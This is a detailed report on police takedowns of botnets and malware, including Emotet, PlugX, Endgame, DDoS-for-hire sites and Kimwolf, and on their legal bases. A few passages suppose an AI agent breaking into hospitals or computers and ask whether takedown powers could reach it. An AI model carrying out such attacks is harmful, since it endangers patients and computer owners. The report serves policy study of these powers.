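The police put a file of their own in place of the Emotet software on servers they controlled. Infected machines downloaded it as a routine update and from then on contacted servers run by the BKA, according to Vumetric's *Emotet malware forcibly removed today by German police update* (2021). The operators could no longer reach those machines, and the police could record the machines' addresses. If the police had only switched the servers off, the infected machines would have kept looking for new ones.

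The addresses went to national response teams, which traced the internet providers so that the providers could warn their customers. More than 50,000 systems connected to the police servers. The American announcement gave a much higher figure of 1.6 million infected computers, but that figure counts internet addresses that appeared to be infected at some point between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. Many of those machines may have been clean or offline by the day of the action, and one machine can use several addresses. The 50,000 is the better guide to how many machines the police are known to have redirected.

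The file also contained a timer. Researchers first thought it would remove Emotet on 25 March, but the file's code counted months from zero, so the date was 25 April. An analysis by the security company Malwarebytes, reposted by Makologics, explains the mistake. On 25 April the file ended Emotet's processes and deleted the settings that restarted it with the computer. Emotet's own program stayed on the disk in quarantine.

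The three-month wait probably helped victims, since it gave providers time to warn them while there were still signs of infection. Victims needed the warning because the file did not remove malware, such as TrickBot, that other criminals had installed through Emotet.

Accounts differ on who delivered the file. SecurityWeek credits the Dutch police, while the Malwarebytes analysis cites a report that it was the BKA. BornCity's *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021* (2021) describes eight control servers with German addresses sending it out. Both forces may well have delivered it. Bertram says the Dutch carried out ZIT's request as "legal hacking" under a new law. Wilde and Landi say this law, in force since 2019, lets police break into a computer and make its data inaccessible.

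The Americans obtained warrants under Rule 41 to put the file on infected computers in the United States. Foreign officers changed the servers in their own countries, and the infected American computers automatically downloaded the update from those servers. The Justice Department stressed that the operation affected only what Emotet's operators had installed, not the computer owners' information.

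But infected machines elsewhere fetched the file too. The American account mentions notices to more than 50 countries about compromised addresses at hosting companies, but it does not mention asking anyone for consent to change victims' computers. French police later did ask for consent before removing the PlugX malware from machines abroad.

### The legal basis in Germany, and the law of 2026

ZIT relied on criminal procedure law. Bertram calls the main court decision a "hybrid order" because it combined elements of a seizure with the use of technical means. The order also covered systems that investigators had not yet found. Otherwise, ZIT would have needed a new order each time the operators moved a server. ZIT also obtained further seizure orders and relied on an *Annexkompetenz*, an implied power to take the steps needed to exercise an express power.

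The argument seems to be that prosecutors may seize a criminal network as evidence, that this network included the malware on victims' machines, and that the police had to change the malware to redirect it. This is fairly persuasive for the redirection, which did collect evidence, but much weaker for the removal in April. Ending an infection protects the victim from future harm, and German law treats averting danger as a separate police task with its own powers. In 2021 the BKA had such powers only in limited fields, such as international terrorism, and state police forces did most of the work of averting danger.

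Critics in Germany therefore argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its authority, and they called for a legal review even though they welcomed the result. They were also concerned that the police had run software on victims' computers without their consent. Germany's Constitutional Court has recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer since 2008. But victims had little reason to go to court, because the police had cleaned their computers for free.

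German politicians and specialists had been arguing about such powers for nearly ten years, according to a comment on an earlier draft law by the think tank interface. The Bundestag finally passed a law on 12 November 2026, and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, has approved it too, as dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* reports. The government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), gave the BKA a new task of averting attacks on computer security. This does not prove that the Emotet operation was unlawful, but it does suggest that the old powers were uncertain. The bill set out what the BKA may do:

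- It may forbid someone to operate a computer system from which a danger comes.
- It may block or redirect dangerous traffic, or order telecommunications companies and digital services to do so. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €500,000.
- It may read, delete or alter data connected with an attack on the system from which the danger comes, without its owner's knowledge if necessary.

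The same powers apply beyond botnets. If an AI agent were breaking into hospitals from a server in Frankfurt, the police could use them against that server, but only spreading lies about somebody would not count as an attack on computer security.

Under the bill, the BKA generally needs a judge's order to enter a private system without consent in a way that lets it collect data. In an emergency, a senior official can approve the measure, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. The bill did not require a judge's order for commercial systems, which would include most rented servers. Parliament tightened the rule so that a system now counts as private if its use is in doubt, according to Reuters' *Bundestag beschließt Gesetz für aktive Abwehr von Cyberangriffen* (2026).

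The opposition voted against the law, and its members complained of overlapping responsibilities and weak oversight. According to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag gibt Sicherheitsbehörden neue Cyberabwehr-Befugnisse*, a Left party member also objected that police need unpatched security flaws to break into attackers' systems, and that criminals and foreign intelligence services can use the same flaws.

Reuters also reports that the police may disable servers abroad, though a German law cannot give consent on another country's behalf. In RUSI's *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive*, Wilde and Landi expect a friendly state to be understanding if foreign police accidentally take one of its servers offline, but a hostile one may not care whether the intruder was a police officer or a soldier. The new powers are therefore easiest to use in countries that would probably have helped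 anyway.

### Emotet's return

Emotet came back in mid-November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown. Researchers saw TrickBot install a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled. TrickBot had survived Microsoft's action in 2020, and Emotet had earlier spread it for years. The security company AdvIntel concluded that members of the ransomware group Conti, which worked closely with TrickBot's operators, had persuaded a former Emotet operator to rebuild Emotet. By March 2022 Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American network company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines.

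It is unclear how many operators the police arrested in January. The security company Intel 471, cited by Data Center Knowledge, reported the arrest of several Ukrainians who allegedly ran the infrastructure. Wilde and Landi also write that police arrested multiple members. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports only that the Ukrainian police said they had identified two citizens who took part. Bertram, whose office ran the German case, mentions searches at the premises of one suspect and two witnesses in Ukraine, followed by questioning, but lists no arrests.

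Her account deserves the most weight, and in any case the police did not catch all of Emotet's key people. In June 2024 they were still publicly asking for information about a man known as "Odd", whom they suspected of leading it. Someone who knew how to rebuild the botnet was free to do so, and TrickBot gave him infected machines to start with.

European participants told Wilde and Landi that they had expected Emotet to return within months and considered almost a year a success. This is a reasonable standard for an operation that left the leaders free, but it measures only how long Emotet was away. Criminals who had rented Emotet could rent something else, so the attacks it had made possible could continue during its ten-month absence. SecurityWeek reported that activity connected with two rival loaders, BazarCall and IcedID, was already increasing in April 2021.

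### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame was partly an answer to this problem. Police in Europe and North America began to attack several competing loaders in the same week, so that customers would have fewer places to go, and they planned further rounds from the start. Europol gave these results for the first three large ones:

| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
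| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, TrickBot | more than 100 | more than 2,000 | 4 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, QakBot, HijackLoader, DanaBot, TrickBot, WarmCookie | about 300 | about 650 | none announced; warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 |

Server counts rose tenfold while domain counts fell from over 2,000 to 20, but neither change shows whether the operation became more effective, because the targets changed from round to round. Rhadamanthys, for example, steals passwords much as StealC does, and its customers also ran their own servers. One server in the middle of a loader network may matter more than a hundred servers run by customers.

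Bumblebee and TrickBot were targets in both of the first two rounds, which suggests that the 2024 action had not eliminated them. Wilde and Landi describe how the FBI took over QakBot in 2023, when it had infected more than 700,000 computers, by redirecting the machines to police servers, much as in the Emotet case. Police targeted QakBot again less than two years later.

In a series of police actions, evidence from one round can start the next. In 2024 the police seized a database of SmokeLoader's customers, who had paid for access to infected computers. In April 2025 Europol announced that investigators had used it to match online nicknames to real people, and that police had arrested some of them or searched their homes. Customers are often easier to reach than sellers because they live in more countries. The database also showed other buyers that a malware service may keep records about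 them.

The police tried to increase this distrust. Their website for the operation had countdowns and animated videos that addressed suspects by their nicknames. Wilde and Landi think disruption can make criminals less willing to trust each other, which is plausible but hard to measure.

The four arrests in 2024 were in Armenia and Ukraine, and the one in November 2025 was in Greece. Many of the suspects German investigators named in 2025 were Russian, and European police could not arrest them in Russia. The operation therefore still relied on cutting off servers in cooperative countries, and the police had to act again in June 2026 against Amadey, StealC and SocGholish.

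Endgame made simultaneous action routine, but each round still needed secret preparation. Police can take that time with a malware service that has run for years and will still be running when they are ready. The same process would be too slow for an AI agent that has just started doing damage, unless the officers could use their contacts without waiting for a common action day.

### What one state can ask of another

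Police cooperation rests on several treaties and EU laws. Those described here mostly help investigators preserve and transfer evidence, and none gives a state a general power to order the shutdown of a system running in another state. When a server goes offline during an action day, an authority in the server's country has normally decided to seize it, or a company there has agreed to act.

A joint investigation team comes closest to letting police from different countries work as if there were no border between them. Two or more states set one up by agreement for a particular case and a limited time. Under EU rules, if the team needs a search in Lyon, its French members can ask French authorities to carry it out without a formal request from abroad. Members can also share what they find within the team. But the search still takes place under French law, and a German member cannot order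 it. Eurojust helps states set up these teams and can pay some of their costs.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, is useful when there is no team and little time. Article 35 requires each country that has joined to have a contact point available at all hours. Police who discover a command server in another of these countries on a Saturday night can call its contact point for technical advice, help finding a suspect or, most often, help preserving data.

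Under Article 29, one state can ask another to preserve stored data quickly, before it sends the full legal request. The data must then stay available for at least 60 days. This stops a host from deleting its logs, but the server can keep sending commands. Although police often want the server left running during an investigation, because an operator who notices nothing will keep producing evidence, preserving the data does not help the people the server is attacking.

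Article 19 of the convention requires each party to let its authorities seize computers in its own territory and make data on them inaccessible. Under Article 31, a state can ask another to search for and seize stored data, and if the other state does this by taking the server away, the server stops running. The other state can refuse, for instance if it believes the request would harm its sovereignty or security.

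Article 32 lets police access data in another country without asking its government, but only if the data is public or someone entitled to disclose it lawfully consents. It does not cover deleting anything or switching anything off. Russia and China have not joined the convention.

Its Second Additional Protocol, open for signature since May 2022, would make some requests faster. Investigators could ask a foreign registrar directly who registered a domain name, or order a foreign provider to hand over a subscriber's details. It also has a procedure for emergencies. The protocol takes effect only after five states ratify it, and by the end of 2023 only Serbia and Japan had done so. It would give police information about the operator of a harmful system, but not control of the system.

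The UN Convention against Cybercrime could include countries that stayed out of the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states, including Russia and China, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. It has its own round-the-clock contact network and rules on preserving data, and it covers help with confiscating equipment used in crimes. Confiscating a server could stop a system running on it, but again the state that has the server decides under its own law, so a government that tolerates botnet operators now could sign the treaty and still find a reason to refuse.

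The EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets an authority give orders across a border. For example, a prosecutor in Spain can send an order for data straight to a provider's representative in Ireland. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. A separate order can require the provider to preserve data for 60 days. The rules also cover companies from outside the EU that offer certain services there, including storing or processing data for users, so they may cover some providers of AI models.

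If so, and if a foreign operator were using such a model to attack a Spanish hospital, the prosecutor might learn within hours whose account it was. The regulation would not let her close the account, but the provider could do so under its terms of use, and it might first learn of the problem from the order for data.

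## PlugX: removing code from computers in other countries, with consent

The removal file that police used against Emotet ended up on computers in countries that had apparently never agreed to it. In 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, found that it could delete another piece of malware, PlugX, from tens of thousands of computers around the world, but it decided to ask governments first. Only a few went ahead, so the operation did not remove PlugX from most of those computers.

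### An abandoned address

PlugX is a remote access trojan, malware that gives an outsider control of a computer and its files. Groups linked to China's Ministry of State Security have used versions of it since 2008. In 2020 Mustang Panda, a group the FBI believes the Chinese government pays, added a worm to PlugX that spreads on USB flash drives. The worm moves the owner's files into a hidden folder and leaves a shortcut in their place. Clicking the shortcut opens the files as usual but also installs PlugX on the computer, which then infects the next drive plugged into it. This let PlugX reach computers with no internet connection and copy files from them onto the drive.

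This version of PlugX took its commands from a single IP address written into the program. Emotet's operators could send infected machines a list of new servers, but computers with this version of PlugX kept contacting the same address, even though by September 2023 no server answered there. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe how they and their colleagues at Sekoia took over the address for $7 and set up a cheap sinkhole, which received about 1,000 requests a second.

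Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims. Over six months, more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted the sinkhole, though only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on a given day. As with Emotet, the total is higher than the number of infected computers, so the daily figure is the better estimate. About 15 countries accounted for more than 80% of the infections, and Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States were among the worst affected, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*.

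Sekoia could also send commands. PlugX encrypts its traffic with a two-part key. An analyst can read one part in the malware, and the command server supplies the other. The malware does not check who runs the server, so whoever holds the address can browse, copy or delete a victim's files. If Sekoia had given up the address, its next owner could have taken over the botnet just as cheaply. Aimé and Meslay warn that anyone able to intercept the traffic could send commands too. These risks were a good reason to remove the malware rather than just keep the address.

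The researchers found two ways to remove PlugX. The server could trigger PlugX's built-in command to delete itself by sending a single reply, identical for every victim. But this left the worm on any infected flash drive, which could infect the computer again. Sekoia also wrote a small program that cleaned the flash drive and made the owner's files visible again. The server had to send six replies to deliver and run this program, which worked only on drives that were plugged in at the time. The program also rearranged people's folders and deleted the files that the worm had collected to steal, which Aimé and Meslay call very intrusive.

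Neither method could reach a computer that was never online or an unplugged flash drive. Sekoia therefore concluded that no single command could eradicate the worm, according to Paganini (2024) in *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*.

### Each state decides for its own territory

Sekoia could have sent the delete command to every infected computer that contacted it, but then a private company would have altered computers in more than 170 countries without permission from their owners or any government. The researchers worried about the legal consequences, so they proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each state decides whether to clean the computers on its territory.

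A national response team or police force that wanted to take part gave Sekoia a list of autonomous systems, which are separately run networks such as those of internet providers. For the next three months, Sekoia would answer any PlugX request from a listed network with a removal command. Sekoia asked for a list of networks because a computer in one country may reach the internet through another, for example by satellite. In a week, it built a website where officials could see the infections in their country and choose which networks or addresses to clean.

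The French authorities gave the work a legal basis. The Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation after Sekoia's report, and on 18 July 2024 it started a removal operation with the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces. Europol offered the method to other countries. Later that month, the prosecutor's office said about a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria had already benefited, according to The Hacker News (2024).

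Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's records and 22 expressed interest in removing the malware, but only ten did so. For these ten countries, the server sent 59,475 removal payloads to 5,539 IP addresses.

These figures do not show how many computers the operation cleaned. The server sent almost eleven payloads per address, perhaps because several infected computers shared one connection, or because flash drives reinfected the same computers. Still, 5,539 addresses is a small number compared with the 90,000 or more that contacted the sinkhole every day. Sekoia said it was not surprised, because the countries that asked for removal were not the most infected and some had listed only a few networks or addresses.

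Some governments only warned people. German authorities passed on information about infections but did not remove the malware, according to heise online's *Botnet Plug-X*. Criticism of the Emotet operation may have made them more careful.

### The American warrants

The United States was one of the most infected countries. In January 2025 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had been deleting PlugX from American computers since August 2024, under nine successive warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. An FBI agent explained the method in the ninth warrant application, which is public as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*.

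By then a French police agency had access to the server at the PlugX address. When an infected computer contacted it, the server used one of the malware's functions to request the computer's IP address. If the address was in the United States, the server sent the self-delete command. PlugX then deleted the files it had created and the registry keys (Windows settings) that launched it when the computer started. It wrote a temporary script and stopped running, and the script deleted the program, its folder and finally itself.

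The FBI tested the command beforehand and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions or send the contents of anyone's files to the server. The test was simpler because the FBI used a function already in the malware rather than put a new program on anyone's computer. However, that function could not clean the flash drives.

The agent assured the court that the command would affect only computers in the United States. Nearly all the affected computers probably were there, but the agent acknowledged in a footnote that an IP address indicates a computer's location only "within limits". For example, a computer in Canada could have connected to the French server from an American IP address if its user had an American virtual private network, a service that relays customers' traffic through its own servers.

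The operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. These figures can't show what share of infected computers the FBI missed, because addresses outnumber computers and the warrants covered only about the last four months of that period. But in December the agent told the court that the removal rate was steady and that many computers were still infected. If the FBI had been close to finishing, the rate should have been falling. The American operation ended when the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

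The FBI wrote to the internet providers for the IP addresses, attached the warrant and a receipt, and asked them to tell their customers about the search. It also planned to post public notices on its own website and the Justice Department's. The rule on remote searches requires only "reasonable efforts" to reach the owner, and the FBI often has only an IP address to identify them. So whether an owner heard about the search depended largely on the provider.

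### How one warrant came to cover many computers

The FBI relied on the 2016 change to Rule 41. Before that change, judges could, with few exceptions, authorise searches only within their own districts. In 2015, the FBI took over a server in North Carolina that hosted child abuse images, kept the site running for two weeks and put tracking software on the devices of more than 1,300 visitors. Some of the people it charged later persuaded courts that the warrant did not cover devices outside the district of the judge who had signed it. According to Wilde and Landi, the Justice Department then lobbied for the rule change.

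The part of the rule used for PlugX applies to investigations of computer damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that Microsoft also uses in its civil suits. The computers must be spread over at least five judicial districts and have been "damaged without authorization". The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and the FBI treated the infection itself as damage. It then described the malware as evidence of the crime and a tool used to commit it, which would allow officers to seize it. The FBI carried out the seizure by deleting the malware. German prosecutors used a similar argument for Emotet. The argument is strained in both countries, because police who seize evidence normally keep it.

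The same clause could cover an AI agent that had broken into computers across the United States and installed software on them. It would not cover an agent running on a server that its operator had rented in the ordinary way, because nobody has damaged that server.

American officials had sent commands to victims' computers before the rule changed. In 2011 the Justice Department moved against Coreflood, a botnet of more than two million computers whose malware recorded what people typed, including bank passwords. The department obtained search warrants for command servers in five states and a seizure warrant for 29 domain names. For the infected computers it used civil law, much as Microsoft had against Waledac a year earlier, and sued 13 unnamed defendants. A judge granted a temporary restraining order that let the department redirect the computers to its own servers and send them a command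 to disable the malware. The department called these measures the first of their kind in the United States.

Ten years later the FBI could use a criminal warrant. In early 2021 a Chinese hacking group was using previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs an organisation's email, to install web shells. These are small scripts that let an intruder control a server through a web page. Microsoft released fixes, but many American organisations did not install them. The FBI obtained a warrant to enter the victims' servers and remove the web shells, and notified the owners afterwards. The FBI entered these computers itself, whereas in the Coreflood case the infected computers had contacted a government server and received a command from it.

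In 2022 the FBI went further against Cyclops Blink, a botnet linked to Russian military intelligence. It deleted the malware and blocked remote access to the infected devices' administrative controls until the owners restored that access. This kept the Russians out but changed how the owners' equipment worked. Legal scholars quoted by Wilde and Landi point out that Rule 41 is a rule of procedure and not a statute, so such operations may not survive a court challenge unless Congress passes a law supporting them.

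### Whether a command sent abroad violates sovereignty

Rule 41 determines which American judge may sign a warrant, but it cannot settle whether Indonesia has to accept a foreign police force deleting a program from a computer in Jakarta.

The case against such commands starts with enforcement jurisdiction. Deleting the program is a police measure that takes effect in Indonesia even if the officer is in Paris. Indonesian law normally governs who may search or alter a computer there, and the Indonesian police may want the malware left in place while they investigate. Good intentions do little to answer this objection, because a government that accepts uninvited help from the French police will find it harder to object when officers from a less friendly state act uninvited too.

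Respecting another state's sovereignty is harder still when somebody has hidden the computer's location, and the 2016 rule allows searches in that case too. One legal scholar quoted by Wilde and Landi argues that police then cannot notify the country or ask for its consent until they have entered the computer. Analysts have warned that police could end up treating every computer of unknown location as domestic, which would give them potentially unlimited reach.

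The case for sending the command is that an infected computer contacts the server by itself, the command removes only what a criminal put there, and the owner would almost certainly want it gone. Leaving a worm in one country also exposes other countries to it. Wilde and Landi add that international custom develops from what states do and what they tolerate. If governments learn of operations like the one against Emotet and do not protest, their silence may eventually count as acceptance. This argument is weaker for secret operations, because a government can hardly accept an operation it does not know about.

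For PlugX, asking for consent first was probably right. Mustang Panda no longer controlled the address, so a country that took six months to decide, or never answered, left its citizens at risk but not under active attack. The wait would have been much harder to defend if the operators had been stealing files through that server every day. One police official told Wilde and Landi that governments will have to find ways to act quickly even when a system is outside their jurisdiction. Sekoia's scheme could help if states agreed on their lists of networks in advance, but in 2024 they started negotiating only after someone had found the malware.

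### Privacy and damage

A state's consent also doesn't mean that the computers' owners have consented. The FBI deleted PlugX from 4,258 computers and networks without first asking their owners, and most owners of infected computers did not know the malware was there.

Critics have objected to this since Coreflood, when the Justice Department promised its command would not harm anyone's computer or give the government access to the data on it. Digital privacy activists were sceptical. An officer who can delete a program remotely may well be able to read files too, and the owner has no practical way to check. One critic cited by Wilde and Landi accepts that governments need to remove malware but thinks using investigative powers to do it stretches criminal warrants "beyond recognition".

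The PlugX warrants listed the steps of the deletion and allowed the FBI to request IP addresses and other technical information, but not to copy the contents of anyone's files. Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to go back to a judge every two weeks and report on its progress. These limits matter, but a judge who hears only from the FBI must largely trust its description of the deletion command.

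A faulty command could also do damage. It is unclear whether the government would have to pay if a command crashed a hospital's computers. No general rule requires outsiders to check the code beforehand. Before the Exchange operation, the FBI had an independent expert assess its method. For PlugX the FBI ran its own tests, but Sekoia had already published its analysis of the command, so other specialists could look for mistakes. Neither operation is known to have broken anything.

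Under Justice Department guidelines, prosecutors should not use a warrant when a less intrusive method would work, unless they need it immediately to prevent injury to people or property. Warning the owners, as the German authorities did, is less intrusive. But it works only if the provider passes on the message and the owner knows what to do about it, and people often leave known problems unfixed, as they did with thousands of Exchange servers. One legal expert compared the web shells to armed bombs that a gang had planted on private property, which the FBI would not leave there while it looked for the owners. The comparison fits the Exchange servers well but PlugX less well, because the defenders already held the address from which PlugX's commands came.

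The FBI's reason for secrecy was also weaker for PlugX. American law lets the FBI wait at most 30 days to tell an owner about such a search, unless the facts justify a longer delay. In December 2024 the agent asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, arguing that publicity could lead the hackers to change the malware. But in April Sekoia had publicly described taking over the address, and in July the Paris prosecutor had announced the removal operation. Someone whose computer the FBI cleaned at the end of August may have waited more than four months to hear about it, and may have kept using an infected flash drive in the meantime.

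## DDoS-for-hire sites, Lumma and Kimwolf: how long takedowns last

Nobody was running PlugX when police began deleting it, so nobody tried to bring it back. But most takedowns target businesses whose owners want to reopen and whose customers can go to a competitor in the meantime. Emotet was gone for ten months and StealC for less than five, but those dates don't show whether victims suffered fewer attacks during that time. Researchers have measured how takedowns affect the number of attacks for one kind of business, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks.

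A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack knocks a target offline by flooding it with traffic from many sources. A DDoS-for-hire site, often called a booter, sells such attacks by subscription to people who may have no technical skill. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of unlimited use at around $20 a month. The attacks typically last five to ten minutes and can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server, though often not a major site. Customers use them to knock opponents out of online games or disrupt school exams. Police believe many customers are minors, so they mostly go after the operators.

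### Half the sites came back, then all of them

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. In a second wave on 5 May 2023, the authorities seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept nearly the same name, changing only the ending. After the second wave, all 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. The operators had become quicker at setting up a replacement. The second time, the nine booters that lost domains in both waves typically had a site running one hour after registering its new name.

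The DDoS-for-hire sites were also moving away from American registrars, which had registered 43 of the 49 domains in the first wave and nine of the 13 in the second. The numbers are small, but each move abroad left the FBI with one more domain it could not get by asking an American company.

Customers were slower to return than the sites. The seized domains had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and two weeks after the first wave their replacements received about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80–90%, slightly more than these rounded figures imply. The seizures badly hurt the booters that lost their domains, but their former customers could buy attacks elsewhere, so the researchers also had to count the attacks.

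### Separating the takedown from Christmas

They used four sets of attack records from July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from networks of honeypots, decoy machines that pose as servers an attacker could misuse. Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender's, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. This works with UDP, an internet protocol that does not verify the sender. The Hopscotch honeypots recorded 4.6 million such attacks, and the AmpPot honeypots recorded 9.8 million.

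The third set was 32.9 million alerts from customers of Netscout, which sells DDoS protection. These cover more kinds of attack but leave out the mildest, which probably include many from booters. The researchers collected the fourth set by visiting 207 booters every Monday and recording how many attacks each claimed to have carried out. Booters have a reason to exaggerate, although in an earlier statistical test their figures behaved like real counts.

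Comparing the weeks before and after the seizures would not be enough, because attacks vary with the season and the first wave came just before Christmas. Vu and colleagues therefore used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that vary widely from week to week. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected weekly attacks) = trend + season + Christmas 2021 + first wave + second wave

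The term for each wave applies only during the weeks when the takedown might have had an effect. Its coefficient measures how far attacks departed from what the trend and season predicted. For Hopscotch, the first-wave coefficient was −0.50, and e^−0.50 is about 0.61, so there were about 39% fewer attacks than expected. The last two columns of the table convert the other coefficients in the same way.

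| Records | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | First wave, against expected level | Second wave, against expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | +27%, not significant |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −33%, not significant |
| Netscout, UDP attacks only | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | +3%, not significant |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | about 0%, not significant |

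The first wave produced a statistically significant drop in attacks in all four datasets, which the paper summarises as 20–40%. The drop lasted at most about six weeks, and in the Hopscotch records attacks then rose above their earlier level. Booters rely heavily on UDP, and Netscout's figures for attacks over TCP, the other main transport protocol, showed no significant drop. This is consistent with an effect on booters rather than on DDoS attacks in general.

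The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Hopscotch's 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3% to a fall of 62%. The results also don't prove that the second wave had no effect. AmpPot's best estimate for that wave is a drop of a third, but it is too imprecise to rule out a small rise, and Hopscotch's estimate is a rise.

Attacks also fell around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, and that drop was significant in two of the four sets. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate for the first wave as an upper bound. They also chose the start and length of each effect period partly by testing which dates fitted the data best, which makes it easier to find an effect. Both points suggest that the takedown reduced attacks by less than the headline figure.

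Some of the authors had helped with the operation. They tested and ranked booters before the seizures, and the team hosted the page that visitors to the seized domains saw, which gave them records of 20.7 million requests that an outsider could not have collected. Their involvement also gave them a reason to hope for good results, but their main finding, that attacks recovered within six weeks, is unfavorable to the police. Their more hopeful claim, that booter users now worry more about arrest, deserves more caution because it depends on a small number of forum posts.

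### Why the attacks recovered

Vu and colleagues think that demand continued after the seizures, and that new booters or other attack methods met it. The two booters that claimed more than half of all attacks survived both waves of seizures. They did not grow much after the first, and most of the recovery came from small new sites.

The first wave had probably driven out the less committed operators. One told his customers that the income was illegal and too risky, and another offered his source code for sale. Most of the operators police faced in May 2023 had already rebuilt once, which may be why the second wave achieved so little. A similar action in December 2018 seized only 15 domains, but attacks took about as long to recover as they did after the much larger action of 2022.

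A cheaper campaign aimed at customers had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, according to earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended, though, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

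In 2022 the agency also tried to make customers distrust the sites. It set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law. These attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, and on their best day they received about a third as many visits as the seized and replacement domains combined. Interest faded after about a week.

Police were still seizing booters more than three years after the first wave. They took down 27 in December 2024, and in April 2026 American authorities seized domains linked to 45 DDoS-for-hire platforms, as Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) reports.

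### Lumma

Lumma, like StealC, is password-stealing malware that criminals rent by subscription. In May 2025 Microsoft obtained an order from a federal court in Georgia and, with its partners, seized, suspended or blocked about 2,300 domains that Lumma depended on. Europol helped deal with domains and servers in Europe. Microsoft had found more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the previous two months.

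On 19 May, the US Justice Department seized two domains where Lumma's customers logged in to use the malware. The next day the operators told customers about three replacements, and the department seized those a day later. However, the authorities announced no arrests, and Microsoft said the main developer was based in Russia.

The security company Trend Micro saw Lumma attacks on its customers return to roughly their usual level between June and July. That covers only one company's customers, but it suggests Lumma recovered about as quickly as the booter market. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* later listed Lumma among networks that authorities had "hampered or rendered nonoperational", and "hampered" describes Lumma better.

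### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Some DDoS attacks come from botnets of routers, cameras and television boxes, and taking down such a botnet can help its competitors. In August 2025 American authorities arrested the alleged operator of the botnet Rapper Bot. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the government estimated Rapper Bot controlled about 65,000 devices just before the arrest. The takedown cut the devices off from their operator but did not fix the weaknesses that had let the botnet infect them.

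Other criminals rushed to take the devices the takedown had freed. Hamid's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a rival botnet, Aisuru, captured more than a quarter of the nearly 95,000. The two totals don't match, but a quarter of either is between 16,000 and 24,000.

This helped Aisuru but didn't account for most of its growth. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* put Aisuru at about 300,000 devices in September 2025, so the captured devices made up less than a tenth. The botnet had also exploited a flaw in the update server of Totolink, a router maker. Totolink fixed the flaw, but Aisuru stayed the same size because the fix didn't remove the malware from devices that were already infected.

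In October 2025 Aisuru's operators used it to launch a variant called Kimwolf. Kimwolf went through residential proxy networks, which route their customers' traffic through devices in other people's homes. It could therefore infect devices that a home router would normally shield from outsiders, while most earlier botnets of this kind looked for devices that anyone could reach from the internet. CyberScoop reports that by January 2026 Kimwolf had taken over more than two million Android television devices.

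Companies acted before the police did. Akamai, which carries and protects internet traffic, worked with others from late 2025 to disrupt the command servers. On 2 January the security company Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf used to spread. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices.

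On 19 March 2026 American investigators seized domains and virtual servers used by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at more than three million devices. The warrants covered infrastructure in the United States. German and Canadian police acted against the suspected operators and other infrastructure on the same day. More than 20 companies and organisations helped, including Amazon, Google, Cloudflare and PayPal.

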